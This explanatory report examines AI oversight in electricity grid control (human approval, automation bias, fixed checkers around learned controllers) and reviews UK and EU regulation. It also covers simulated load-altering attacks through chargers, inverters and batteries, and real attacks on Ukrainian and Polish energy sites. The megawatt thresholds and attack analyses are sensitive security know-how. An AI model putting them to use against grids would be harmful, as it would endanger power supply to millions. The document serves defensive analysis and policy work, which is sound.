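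The UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) excludes detailed cyber security policy under its terms of reference, so it leaves out most of the question of attackers who use AI. The government has promised to respond to the review in an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, due before the end of 2026. It also issued a call for evidence on the same day as the review, with replies due by 6 November. The questions included how to "stage autonomy safely".

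### Whether a person should approve each action

Ofgem's position is that individuals and organisations must remain accountable for decisions with operational or safety consequences, however automated the process. This was the main message of one of the regular sessions it runs for energy companies to test their AI plans against the rules, according to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by AMO, a trade body for meter operators. The most obvious way to keep people accountable is to require human approval, so that a named person is responsible for each decision. The person approving can also use knowledge that may not be in the data, such as that a repair crew is working on a line.

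The government's vision sets out the case against relying on operators to oversee the software. An operator may be formally responsible for a network but unable to scrutinise software that processes thousands of variables a second. The software uses more information than the operator has, so the operator has little basis for challenging its advice. Operators may also lose skill over time, because people who rarely make decisions get worse at making them. They would then be asked to take over when the software could not cope.

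Operators can also start approving recommendations out of habit. Suppose a program is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations and an operator sees one every 13 seconds. The operator would see about one bad recommendation in 36 hours of work, after approving thousands of good ones, and would have 13 seconds to spot it. The error rate here is invented, while the 13-second interval is real. More accurate software makes the problem worse because operators see errors less often.

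Separating the layers of control resolves part of this disagreement. Relays act too fast for anyone to approve each action, so people approve their settings in advance, and the German and British cases show how important it is to get those settings right. A learned controller acting within seconds would also have to be judged in advance, by what it is allowed to do. Spain's hand-switched reactors suggest that insisting on human action can do harm.

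Approval is still worth having for decisions that take minutes or hours, provided the approver has a trusted source of information besides the program making the recommendation. The operators in Ohio had full authority and an hour to use it, but no second source that they trusted. An approver who sees only the program's picture of the grid is in much the same position.

The government suggests introducing the software in stages. In shadow operation, the software makes decisions that nobody carries out, and staff compare them with their own. Responsibility then passes to it gradually. Shadow operation is good at revealing everyday mistakes but slow to reveal rare ones. As a rule of thumb, to be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in N years, one needs about 3N years without seeing it, so ruling out a failure that occurs once in 23 years would take about 69 years of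 shadow operation. Rare events therefore also require simulation, despite the gaps already described, and limits on the harm a wrong decision can do.

### Fixed limits around a learned controller

The usual proposal is to let the learned program suggest actions and have a simpler, fixed program check them. The checker calculates how each action would change line flows and voltages, and blocks any action that would push them outside set limits. Engineers can test it thoroughly because it contains no learned behaviour. If it blocks an action, or the learned program stops responding, control returns to the ordinary rules. Relays remain as a last defence.

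This check helps a great deal with bad decisions but much less with bad information. Suppose the two parallel lines, each carrying 100 MW, have a limit of 120 MW each. If consistent false readings put the flow on each line at 70 MW, the controller may propose sending another 40 MW down each. The checker, using the same readings, calculates 110 MW and allows it, but the real flow becomes 140 MW. The backup regulator in the Merrimack Valley failed for the same reason. To catch this kind of error, a checker needs some measurements of its own.

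A checker also needs the right limits. One that separately tested each step the Spanish operators took to damp the oscillations, using the legal maximum voltage as its limit, would have approved them all. Limits on how fast a controller may act and how much power it may move in an hour would catch some such sequences. They would also slow the controller in a real emergency, so somebody has to decide whether it is worse to miss a harmful sequence or to delay an emergency response.

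The safeguards a tool needs depend on what happens if it fails. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook* (2026) has companies work out the consequences of failure first, then choose engineering and operational safeguards to match. A forecast that staff can compare with two others needs fewer safeguards than a program that operates switches directly. The government also warns that if the system operator and the big generators all depend on the same cloud provider, one fault there could disable them together, a danger that a checker on one program cannot address. It wants operators to keep a less automated mode they can return to, which is of little use unless staff practise it.

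### Ofgem's guidance and the EU AI Act

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (13 May 2026) says that AI in linked infrastructure could cause power cuts if companies manage it badly. It asks them to set a strategy, make named people accountable, bring in independent challenge and control changes to the software over its whole life. These are good practices to follow alongside existing licence conditions, not new duties, and Ofgem thinks the rules are adequate for now. The guidance covers current AI and does not try to anticipate changes to the whole system, so it largely leaves autonomous control of the grid for later.

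Ofgem distinguishes AI, which "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", from other software, which may be. This is optimistic about other software. FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software, and it passed its tests despite containing an ordinary bug. The difference is one of degree, but it is real, because engineers could eventually find the faulty lines of code in the alarm program, while a neural network may have no such lines.

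The guidance does not specify what evidence would be enough to let an AI tool run part of a network. Ofgem is consulting on that question in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, and has proposed a technical sandbox where companies could test systems before using them live. Companies seem to want an answer. Participants in a February session, summarised in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), stressed that the benefits of AI come only once a company can show that the AI is safe and secure.

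The European Union's AI Act goes further and imposes legal duties. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make the systems accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee the systems and to override or stop them. They don't have to approve every action, so the Act allows controllers that act within seconds.

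The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

It is not entirely clear which grid software counts as a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could well cover a program that redirects power flows. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as things that protect the system without being necessary for it to function. A program that runs the grid might not fit that description, because the grid depends on it. Most forecasting and maintenance tools probably do not qualify under either description, even though a bad forecast can leave an operator short of reserve.

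### Whether AI tools have prevented failures

The evidence so far is mostly about money and accuracy. The best example is Open Climate Fix's forecasts, which reportedly cut spending on reserves by £30 million. NESO has used the better forecasts to hold smaller reserves, just as it used the new relay settings to run with less inertia. That may be a good bargain for customers, but the saving cannot also count in full as a gain in safety.

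The heatwave comes closer to being a case where AI prevented a power cut. Forecasting unusual demand gives the control room hours to start more generation, and a large enough error in the older model could have left it short of supply. But staff were already correcting that model, so nobody can say that the AI made the difference. The case for maintenance tools may be stronger, because replacing a transformer before it fails means one less fault on the grid. Showing that these tools prevent power cuts would require comparing failure rates between similar equipment with and without the software over several years.

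The problems already described had simpler remedies, such as a test signal for Ohio's alarms and a survey of relay settings in Britain and Spain. AI might have helped people notice these problems sooner by searching fault records or comparing thousands of settings with the rules. Software used this way doesn't control the grid, and an engineer can check each finding before anyone acts on it.

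## Attacks that switch many chargers, heat pumps or solar inverters at once

Chargers, heat pumps and solar inverters take instructions from servers that belong to many different companies. Someone who gained control of one of these servers could switch thousands of devices at once, even if the grid operator's own control room is secure. When the devices consume power, engineers call this a load-altering attack. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) defines it as taking over many high-power internet-connected devices and changing their demand together to disturb frequency and voltage. The supply-side version uses solar inverters or batteries to remove or add generation.

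No attack of this kind is publicly known to have caused a power cut. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and their results differ. In one, an extra 210 MW of demand blacks out most of Poland. In another, an extra 8,227 MW on a North American grid only makes relays disconnect 5 per cent of demand.

### A lasting step and repeated switching

If 1 GW of hijacked heaters switch on and stay on, grid frequency falls as it would after the loss of a 1 GW power station. The N-1 rule already prepares the grid for such a loss, as long as it is no larger than the largest one planned for. Switching off 1 GW of solar panels has the same effect. Switching off 1 GW of demand, or making batteries discharge at 1 GW, raises frequency instead.

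Switching devices on and off repeatedly makes frequency swing above normal as well as below it, because reserves take time to respond. Starting another power station doesn't solve the problem, because the load keeps changing. Myrén and colleagues simulated repeated changes equal to 8 per cent of Swedish generation. Frequency moved between about 49.4 and 50.5 Hz, and fell no lower than after a single lasting change of the same size. The swings did not grow, even in a run of nearly three hours. The danger the researchers saw was stress on generators and other equipment, some of which might disconnect to protect itself.

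That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model has only three generators and can hardly reproduce the slow oscillations between distant regions that a rhythmic load could make worse.

### The 2018 warning and the 2019 reply

Researchers had described load-altering attacks by 2011, but *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) made the idea widely known. When grid operators plan, they assume that customers will use about as much power as they did before in similar weather. An attacker who controlled enough internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters could make that assumption wrong. The number of devices needed seemed plausible at the time, because hijackers had recently used a network of about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices to attack websites.

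Soltan and colleagues simulated three kinds of harm. The first was a collapse in frequency. On a small standard model with nine nodes, a sudden 30 per cent rise in demand caused every generator to disconnect. They calculated that switching on 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each would cause this rise. The number is that small because the whole model grid had about 300 MW of demand, as much as one large data centre. On the cold November day in 2025 described earlier, 30 per cent of Britain's average demand was about 12 GW.

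The second kind of harm was a cascade of overloaded lines. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 per cent rise in demand, or 210 MW, caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86 per cent of the load. In a model of the 2004 grid, a 1 per cent rise disconnected one line and nobody lost power. The third kind of harm was financial. A 5 per cent rise at peak times could increase the cost of running the Polish grid by about 20 per cent, because the operator would have to use expensive reserve plants.

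A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, simulated similar attacks on a detailed model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Their simulations included automatic load shedding and the delays built into relays.

| Sudden change in demand | Size (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent rise | 823 | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 Hz and no protection acts |
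| 10 per cent rise | 8,227 | Relays disconnect 5 per cent of demand within about three seconds, and no further lines overload |
| 30 per cent rise | 24,700 | Relays disconnect up to a quarter of demand, and parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
| 30 per cent fall | 24,700 | A quarter of generation disconnects, and frequency returns close to normal |

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies modelled protection. *BlackIoT* assumed that a line disconnects as soon as its flow exceeds its rating. A real relay trips after a delay, which is longer when the overload is small, because a line takes time to heat up and sag. *BlackIoT* also left load shedding out of the frequency simulation, so nothing stopped the fall in frequency before the generators disconnected.

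Huang and colleagues raised the simpler objection that a grid that collapses when demand rises by 1 per cent, as the Polish model did, would probably not survive the loss of a large power station either, so the model cannot have met the N-1 rule. Texas, for comparison, keeps 2,700 MW of reserves in case two nuclear units fail together. They put its peak demand at around 70 GW, so a 1 per cent rise would be about 700 MW, roughly a quarter of those reserves.

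The reply is the stronger of the two studies on frequency, but even its good outcomes include large power cuts. Disconnecting 5 per cent of demand on that grid would cut off about 4,100 MW, more than four times the demand disconnected in Britain in 2019. The study also assumes that every relay is set correctly and works. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that past blackouts have begun with a relay that was set wrongly or failed, and wrong settings contributed to both the British power cut and the Iberian blackout. Load shedding can also disconnect small generators along with customers, as it seems to have done in Britain. But it would cut off some of the hijacked devices too, leaving an attacker less load for a second attempt.

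The 2018 group's later paper, *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks*, describes ways to set the output of power stations so that no line overloads immediately after an attack. If lines can tolerate a brief overload, the operator can instead check in advance that it could clear the overload quickly. The first method adds to running costs because the operator will sometimes have to use a more expensive plant in a better location.

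### How much load it would take in Britain

Maksud and Lakshminarayana, at the University of Warwick, used NESO's published model of the British transmission network, which has 36 zones and about 40 GW of demand. They increased the load in one zone in larger and larger steps until frequency reached the limits that matter to the operator, then repeated the test with batteries that respond to frequency.

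| Fast battery response (MW) | Added load that takes frequency to 49.5 Hz (MW) | Added load that takes frequency to 48.8 Hz (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,027 |
| 400 | 1,116 | 1,431 |
| 500 | 1,174 | 1,541 |
| 600 | 1,222 | 1,633 |

The last column gives the added load that triggers load shedding. It would take about 147,000 chargers at 7 kW each to add 1,027 MW, and about 220,000 to add 1,541 MW. All of them would have to be plugged into cars that were not already charging. Each extra megawatt of batteries raised the load-shedding threshold by roughly a megawatt. A fixed increase in load produced nearly the same lowest frequency in each of the five zones tested.

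Without batteries, it takes only 127 MW more load to trigger load shedding than to breach the statutory limit, probably because the model's other reserves ran out. With 1,027 MW of extra load, frequency took 108 seconds to fall to 48.8 Hz, whereas the formula gives about 4.5 seconds for a grid with 96 GW·s of stored energy and no response. The difference implies that some response held frequency up for most of that time before it became insufficient.

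The 1,027 MW figure is too pessimistic for the real grid, which does have fast batteries. In August 2019, reserves at first stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz after a loss of nearly 1,500 MW. NESO now expects to plan for losses of up to 1,800 MW, more than any threshold in the table. An attack of 1,541 MW would therefore be serious, but it should not cause load shedding if all the reserves worked and nothing else failed.

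Other features of the model could make it too optimistic. Its network comes from a 2013 planning document, and it assumes that every spinning generator stores as much energy as it would produce in five seconds at its rated output. If 30 GW of such machines were running, the grid would have 150 GW·s of inertia, nearly 50% more than the 102 GW·s minimum that Ofgem approved in 2026. The study assumes the attacker already controls the devices, so its thresholds don't indicate how likely an attack is.

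The study's most useful result for designers of chargers is that spreading an increase in demand over a few seconds gives reserves time to act. When the 1,541 MW increase arrived in three steps over five seconds rather than all at once, frequency took 85 seconds to fall to 48.8 Hz instead of 28. An 881 MW increase spread out in this way never took frequency below 49.8 Hz. The delay did not remove the shortage, and in each case frequency settled at the same level as without the delay. Britain's rule of a random delay of up to ten minutes should work far better than five seconds, provided the delay is built into the charger and no remote command can cancel it.

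### Sweden's flexible capacity

Myrén and colleagues based their estimate of what an attacker might be able to control on a forecast by the Swedish grid operator, which estimated that devices able to change their power on request would total 1,747 MW in 2025 and 8,000 MW in 2030. The simulated attacks copied three real losses of 1,400 MW, 1,675 MW and 2,130 MW. Each simulated attack took frequency below 49.5 Hz. The largest took it to 49.17 Hz, compared with 49.3 Hz in the real event, which started from a slightly higher frequency.

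The conclusion that such attacks were already feasible in 2025 is a stretch, because the largest of the three needs more than the whole 1,747 MW and the other two need 80 and 96 per cent of it. All three real losses took frequency below 49.5 Hz, and the grid recovered each time without disconnecting customers.

They fitted a line to their simulations that puts the lowest frequency at 49.92 Hz, minus 0.06 Hz for every 1 per cent of average Swedish generation that an attacker switches. By that formula, an attacker would need to switch nearly 19 per cent to reach 48.8 Hz, where load shedding begins in Sweden too. That is about 3,300 MW in 2025, almost twice the flexible capacity. Average demand should grow to 25,800 MW by 2030, so 19 per cent would then be about 4,800 MW, or 60 per cent of the projected capacity. Both figures extend the line beyond the largest loss they checked against a real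 event, and the nine-node model is only a scaled stand-in for Sweden.

The projection also changes what an attacker would have to control. Of the 8,000 MW in 2030, hydrogen plants account for 4,400 MW, large batteries for 1,200 MW, and heat pumps and car chargers together for only 1,800 MW. Hydrogen plants are large industrial sites, which are easier to protect than a million homes, but an attacker would need to control far fewer of them. Several Swedish hydrogen projects have since been delayed, so the 2030 figure may be too high.

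A sudden surplus of power changed the grid's frequency slightly more than a shortage did. A 12 per cent fall in demand raised frequency by 0.88 Hz, while a 12 per cent rise lowered it by 0.83 Hz. Sweden also has less reserve for reducing generation than for increasing it. Even so, a sudden injection of 1,000 MW from batteries raised frequency only to 50.4 Hz without reserves. With reserves, frequency stayed within the normal range, but this assumes that they respond instantly, which real reserves do not.

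### Overloaded lines and divided charging networks

An attack too small to endanger frequency can still overload lines. If demand rises in one district and falls by the same amount in another, total demand and frequency stay the same, but power takes different routes. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) examined this on a reconstruction of the German transmission grid. Germany's public chargers have a combined capacity of 6.6 GW and belong to more than 11,000 operators, but the 20 largest own 58 per cent of that capacity. The simulated attacker could change total demand by no more than 600 MW, roughly the reserve that Germany contributes to frequency control, so frequency was never at risk.

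An attacker who controlled two large operators could overload two to four lines or transformers, depending on demand and the weather. With ten operators, the attacker could overload six to twelve. The N-1 rule covers the loss of only one, so even the smaller attack would force the grid operator to act quickly. The model does not simulate what happens after an overload, so it does not show whether a blackout would follow.

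Kuroptev and colleagues propose dividing each large operator's control system into separate segments, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot reach the rest. When no segment controlled more than 50 MW, an attacker who captured ten segments could overload only one line. This limit required 86 segments for the 20 operators. A more carefully optimised division needed 70, but a flat limit is easier to write into a regulation and to check.

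The study's assumptions favour the attacker. It assumes that 70 per cent of charging capacity is in use, that every idle charger has a car ready to charge, and that all the charging cars can feed power back, which few cars can do today. It also assumes that the attacker knows the grid perfectly. But it leaves out home chargers, of which there are many more. It also requires segments to have no weakness in common. Two segments running the same supplier's software could fail together, even if a regulator recorded them as separate. Making them independent could require different staff, hardware and software, and the study does not estimate the cost.

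### Solar inverters

Unlike heaters, inverters can change reactive power as well as ordinary power, so an attacker can use them to act directly on voltage. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) counted 66,379 solar devices visible from the public internet in more than 150 countries. At least 11,826 had known security weaknesses. They then modelled the Hawaiian island of Oahu, where 571 such installations had a combined capacity of 41.1 MW. In the worst case, misuse of these devices pulled voltage more than 10 per cent below normal at 18 of the model's 37 nodes and overloaded 6 of its 89 lines.

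Raymaker and colleagues argue that attacks on solar generation need far fewer devices than attacks on demand. Their figures support this only in part, since they are for Oahu, a small island grid, and a national grid would be harder to disturb. They also inferred what an intruder could do from the devices' documentation and what the devices showed publicly, and they call the result an upper bound. The difference between solar and demand may also shrink, because Kuroptev and colleagues suggest that hijacked electric cars, like solar inverters, could alter their reactive power, though they did not model this.

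Estimates of how much hijacked solar generation would be dangerous for continental Europe range from 3 to 10 GW. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, warns that losing control of 3 GW could have serious implications. The connected European grid keeps reserves for a loss of that size. Forescout, an American security company, uses 4.5 GW, which earlier research estimated would be enough of a loss to bring frequency down to 49 Hz and start load shedding. DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) reports that experts put the amount needed for a serious effect at 6 to 10 GW.

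The three figures are compatible if 3 GW uses up the reserves, 4.5 GW starts to disconnect customers and more than 6 GW threatens the whole grid. All three concern frequency, but the Iberian grid collapsed because of high voltage, so a smaller loss in a weak area could do more damage than these estimates suggest.

Forescout, which sells products that detect such attacks, points out that the 4.5 GW an attacker would need is less than 2 per cent of Europe's 270 GW of solar capacity. That understates the task, because panels seldom produce at full capacity. When they produce a third of it, an attacker would need 5 per cent of them, and at night there is nothing to switch off. In 2025 Forescout found 46 new flaws in the products of three large makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA, which have since fixed them. In its report, quoted by SecurityWeek, Forescout wrote only that "we can hypothesize" that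 someone controlling a large fleet of these inverters could make a grid unstable.

### Shutdowns and hidden parts

Most inverters report to an online service run by their maker, which can use it to change their settings. Remote updates could have spared Germany most of the site visits it needed to replace its 50.2 Hz rule, but the same service can also switch the inverters off. According to Euronews's report on the DNV study, more than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, each control significantly more than 3 GW of installed capacity. Firstpost reports that Huawei is the leading supplier in Europe, and that generation has spread to millions of roofs while control of it has become more centralised.

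At least one maker has disabled inverters abroad, and an ordinary commercial dispute may be reason enough to do so. Reuters reported that inverters in the United States and elsewhere stopped working in November 2024 after a command from China. The case involved a commercial dispute between Deye, the Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Reuters could not establish how many devices were affected, and there was no report of trouble on the grid.

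Reports of hidden communication parts are much less certain. In May 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. The sources did not name the makers or say how many products were involved, and nobody has published a technical analysis that others could check. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the report as a smear. An undocumented radio can also have an innocent explanation, such as a manufacturer using the same circuit board in several products. The reports justify inspecting equipment, but they are weak evidence of a plan to attack a grid.

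Replacing Chinese suppliers would be slow and expensive. Europe can buy inverters from the German company SMA, so *As Europe welcomes Chinese solar, some see a Trojan horse* (2026) overstates the case for inverters when it describes Chinese technology as the only kind Europe can turn to for a cheaper and more independent energy system. But SMA was also one of the three makers in whose products Forescout found flaws. Buying European equipment therefore protects against a hostile maker, but the equipment may still have flaws if its maker is careless.

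### Batteries as a defence and as a target

The batteries that raised the threshold in the Warwick study could also be hijacked. If attackers make 500 MW of batteries charge at full power when they should be discharging at full power to support the grid, the difference is 1,000 MW. Britain had roughly 4.5 GW of batteries in 2024, and the government projects 23 to 27 GW by 2030, according to New Energy World's *Attacks on UK battery storage are predicted to occur within the next* (2026).

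The most alarming forecast is from Centrii, which assesses cyber risk for owners of energy infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It estimates the chance of a major cyberattack on British batteries by 2031 at 92 per cent with present security practices, 78 per cent with moderate measures, and 61 per cent with compulsory certification and regular drills. Centrii ran 10,000 simulations to get these figures, but repeating a simulation does not make its assumptions more accurate, and there have been no attacks of this kind to check them against.

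Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026) reports Centrii's estimate that an attacker who controlled 29 per cent of British battery capacity could black out the whole country, at a cost of £2 billion to £10 billion. That share of the 2024 fleet is 1.3 GW. If all of it switched from full discharge to full charge, the balance between supply and demand would shift by 2.6 GW, well above the 1.8 GW loss that NESO expects to plan for. Load shedding would then be likely, but all 67 million people would lose power only if load shedding failed too.

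The Texan figure is harder to believe. Centrii says that 5.4 per cent of the state's batteries could be enough to destabilise its grid. For that share to exceed the 2,700 MW of reserves Texas keeps, the state would need 50 GW of batteries, or 25 GW if the attacked batteries all switched from discharging at full power to charging at full power. Texas had far less than 25 GW in 2025.

### Rules for load controllers and foreign equipment

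Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend existing cyber security rules to companies that can remotely control more than 300 MW of demand. They would have to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Energy Act 2023 separately allows licences, which could also cover smaller firms.

The European Union has mostly regulated operators and products. SolarPower Europe says this leaves a gap because the law makes a plant's operator responsible for security, but a rooftop system has no professional operator and is too small to count as critical infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, including inverters, but only partly covers the online services and other systems that connect them. SolarPower Europe wants control of small solar systems to stay within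 the EU or in countries with equivalent security, much as European privacy law restricts where personal data may go.

In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including energy. Neither measure requires owners to remove every Chinese inverter already on a roof.

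The United States declared a national emergency in August 2026 over foreign equipment on the grid. According to Batteries International, the declaration is meant to protect battery storage and the wider power system from "Trojan horse-style attacks". An earlier emergency order on foreign grid equipment, from May 2020, had little lasting effect because the next administration suspended it in January 2021.

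### Do the thresholds match the megawatts?

The British threshold of 300 MW is reasonable for protecting grid frequency. In the Warwick model, load shedding started at 1,027 MW without batteries and at 1,541 MW with 500 MW of batteries, so no exempt company could cause it alone on a healthy grid. Four companies just below the threshold could together exceed the first figure, and six could exceed the second. An attacker would normally have to break into each company, unless they all relied on the same software supplier or cloud service.

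A 300 MW limit looks too high to prevent overloaded lines. In the German study, an attacker who captured ten segments, each limited to 300 MW, could still overload as many as eight lines or transformers, compared with twelve when there was no limit. The number fell to one only when the limit was 50 MW. Britain's grid has different weak points from Germany's, so the 50 MW figure can't simply be applied there, but a threshold chosen to protect frequency will not necessarily protect the lines.

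The British threshold also has a different purpose from the limit in the German study. It determines which companies must have good security, but a company that complies may still control 2 GW from one system. A successful attack on that company would be as serious as if it had not complied. National Grid ESO's proposal to treat an aggregator's failure as an event the grid must survive would address this.

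Thresholds for solar equipment fit the models least well because they are based on the size of each site. Three hundred thousand rooftop systems of 10 kW total 3 GW, but each is far below Lithuania's 100 kW threshold. If they all connect to the same manufacturer, one command could switch off as much generation as Europe's reserves can replace. A threshold based on the total capacity that one company or piece of software can control would cover that case, regardless of which country the equipment came from.

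## Attacks on grid control systems in Ukraine and Poland

Attackers in Ukraine have cut off customers' power by taking over the grid's own control equipment, whereas attacks through household devices have caused blackouts only in simulations. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 energy sites in Poland on a single day, but no customer lost electricity or heat.

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

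On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of staff computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They used them to open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect lines to the grid, at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* puts the number at 250,000 residents. The intruders had also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and the companies ran some substations manually for months.

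In December 2016, a program opened the breakers at one transmission substation north of Kyiv, and part of the capital lost about 200 MW of supply for roughly an hour. A year earlier, attackers had clicked on each breaker themselves. The new software, which researchers named Industroyer, sent the commands automatically, in the same format as the control room's messages. A program like this can act faster than people and, in principle, at many substations at once.

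But the program did less than the people had. Dragos, an American company that protects industrial control systems, later concluded that the attackers had also meant to disable protection relays, which would have left equipment unprotected when staff restored power. The attempt failed because of errors in the program, and staff restored supply by hand.

In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders and the Slovak security company ESET found a newer version of the program at a regional electricity company before it could cut off anyone's power. A Ukrainian official estimated that 2 million people might have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Another attack, in October 2022, caused a power cut on a day of mass missile strikes. The security company Mandiant investigated but did not publish how many customers lost power or for how long.

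Automation partly explains why the later attempts achieved less than the attackers intended. An attack program has to match each substation's equipment exactly, and it cannot improvise when a command fails, as a human attacker can. Ukrainian staff also knew how to run substations by hand, and after 2015 they were looking for intruders. If the lines and transformers are intact, a crew can close a breaker within moments of arriving. Missiles have done far more harm to Ukraine's grid than cyberattacks have, because a destroyed transformer can take many months to replace. Even the 2015 attack disconnected only a fifth as many customers as Britain's accidental power cut of August 2019, though for longer.

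### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

On 30 January 2026, CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to computer attacks, published the main account of the Polish attacks, the *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It describes attacks on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, against at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant serving almost half a million heating customers, and an unrelated manufacturer. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because the attackers tried to destroy equipment and data and asked for no ransom.

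The number of farms affected is uncertain. The network company Enea Operator (2026) reported in slides published in June that the attack had affected more farms than the report suggested, and a second heat and power plant. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* put the number of affected connection points at more than 30, without giving a total.

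Each farm joins the grid at an unmanned substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kV. The substation has protection relays, usually a computer that displays its condition, and a remote terminal unit, which is a controller that sends readings to the local network company and passes the company's instructions to the equipment. The attackers corrupted or erased the software in remote terminal units, which then could not start. They also wiped some of the display computers and made communications devices unreachable, which slowed repairs. At two sites they disabled protection relays.

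The farms kept generating whatever power the wind and sun allowed because a remote terminal unit does not run the turbines or solar panels. Each turbine and inverter has its own controller, and the breaker that connects the farm to the grid stays closed until a relay or a command opens it. If the owners had set the farms to stop when they lost contact, the same damage would have disconnected them all.

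The disabled relays were a more immediate danger. According to *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage*, by OMICRON, which sells test and monitoring equipment for substations, a short circuit may not be cleared promptly without a working relay. Protection elsewhere on the network would normally act as a backup, but more slowly, and it might disconnect a larger area. No such fault appears to have occurred before repairs.

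### The heat and power plants

At the larger heat and power plant, the attackers tried to destroy data on office computers and servers. Security software detected the file changes and stopped the damage on more than 100 machines. A second attempt that day, with a slightly altered program, also failed. The attackers overwrote parts of some server disks, but heat supply continued. According to Zero Day, ESET thought the program targeted computers that staff would have needed to recover from a power cut, and would not have wiped the equipment that controls the grid.

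The plant's logs recorded an intruder studying its control systems between March and July 2025, but CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group carried out the December attack.

The attack on the manufacturer used a different file-destroying program, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. The program's method of overwriting files looked like a shortcut but was slower than overwriting them completely. Using AI does not seem to have made this attack more effective.

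The attackers did the most physical harm at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and of the plant's water treatment system, and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. The plant's combined production of electricity and heat stopped. Prime Minister Donald Tusk mentioned two heat and power plants in January, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), but CERT Polska did not publish an account of the smaller one until 8 August.

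Staff began recovery at about 7.30 by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of the control programs. The attackers remained in the network until about 10.10. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant had failed to keep the attackers out, but its usable backups seem to have mattered more.

The staff did not recognise the attack because contractors were doing maintenance at the time. They assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and investigated for more than three months. Resetting the controllers had deleted their logs, and the attackers had wrecked the device they had used to get in. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures with the European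 Union's narrower reporting rules. The advice would lead to many more reports, most of them about ordinary faults. But this attack would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error if the plant had reported only known attacks.

### Losing view, control and supply

Dragos' *ELECTRUM*, a summary of the company's own investigation, lists loss of view and loss of control among the effects in Poland, but no loss of supply to customers. Loss of view means staff cannot see the condition of equipment, and loss of control means they cannot change it remotely. A comparison with earlier cases shows that any one of these three losses can occur without the others.

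| Case | View | Remote control | Customers' supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Alarms lost | Kept | Lost about two hours later |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Partly lost | Lost | Lost for one to six hours |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Partly lost | Lost for the turbine and water treatment | Kept |

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, the Polish network companies could tell immediately that something was wrong. Luckily, they did not urgently need to change the farms' output.

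The same damage could have been more serious on a windy day with low demand. An operator with too much generation normally tells wind farms to produce less, and farms that cannot receive the instruction keep adding to the surplus. The operator can turn down other power stations or send crews to disconnect the farms, but crews take time to reach 30 sites in a snowstorm. Loss of control therefore reduces the grid's margin even when it does not affect supply, as an unavailable reserve plant does.

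### Could the attack have caused a blackout?

Polish ministers disagreed in public about how serious the threat had been. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said the country had come "very close to a blackout" (Antoniuk, *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*). Later that week, Tusk said that critical infrastructure had never been under threat, by which he meant the transmission network and anything else that keeps the whole system safe.

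The technical evidence better supports Tusk's account. The Polish transmission operator found no effect on the grid's stability. CERT Polska also says analyses show that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating, but it has not published the calculations.

*Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, or 5 per cent of Poland's output. That capacity equals about 4 per cent of the record 30 GW that Poland produced on 14 January 2026. Poland belongs to the connected European grid, so losing 1.2 GW at once would have used about 40 per cent of that grid's 3 GW of reserves.

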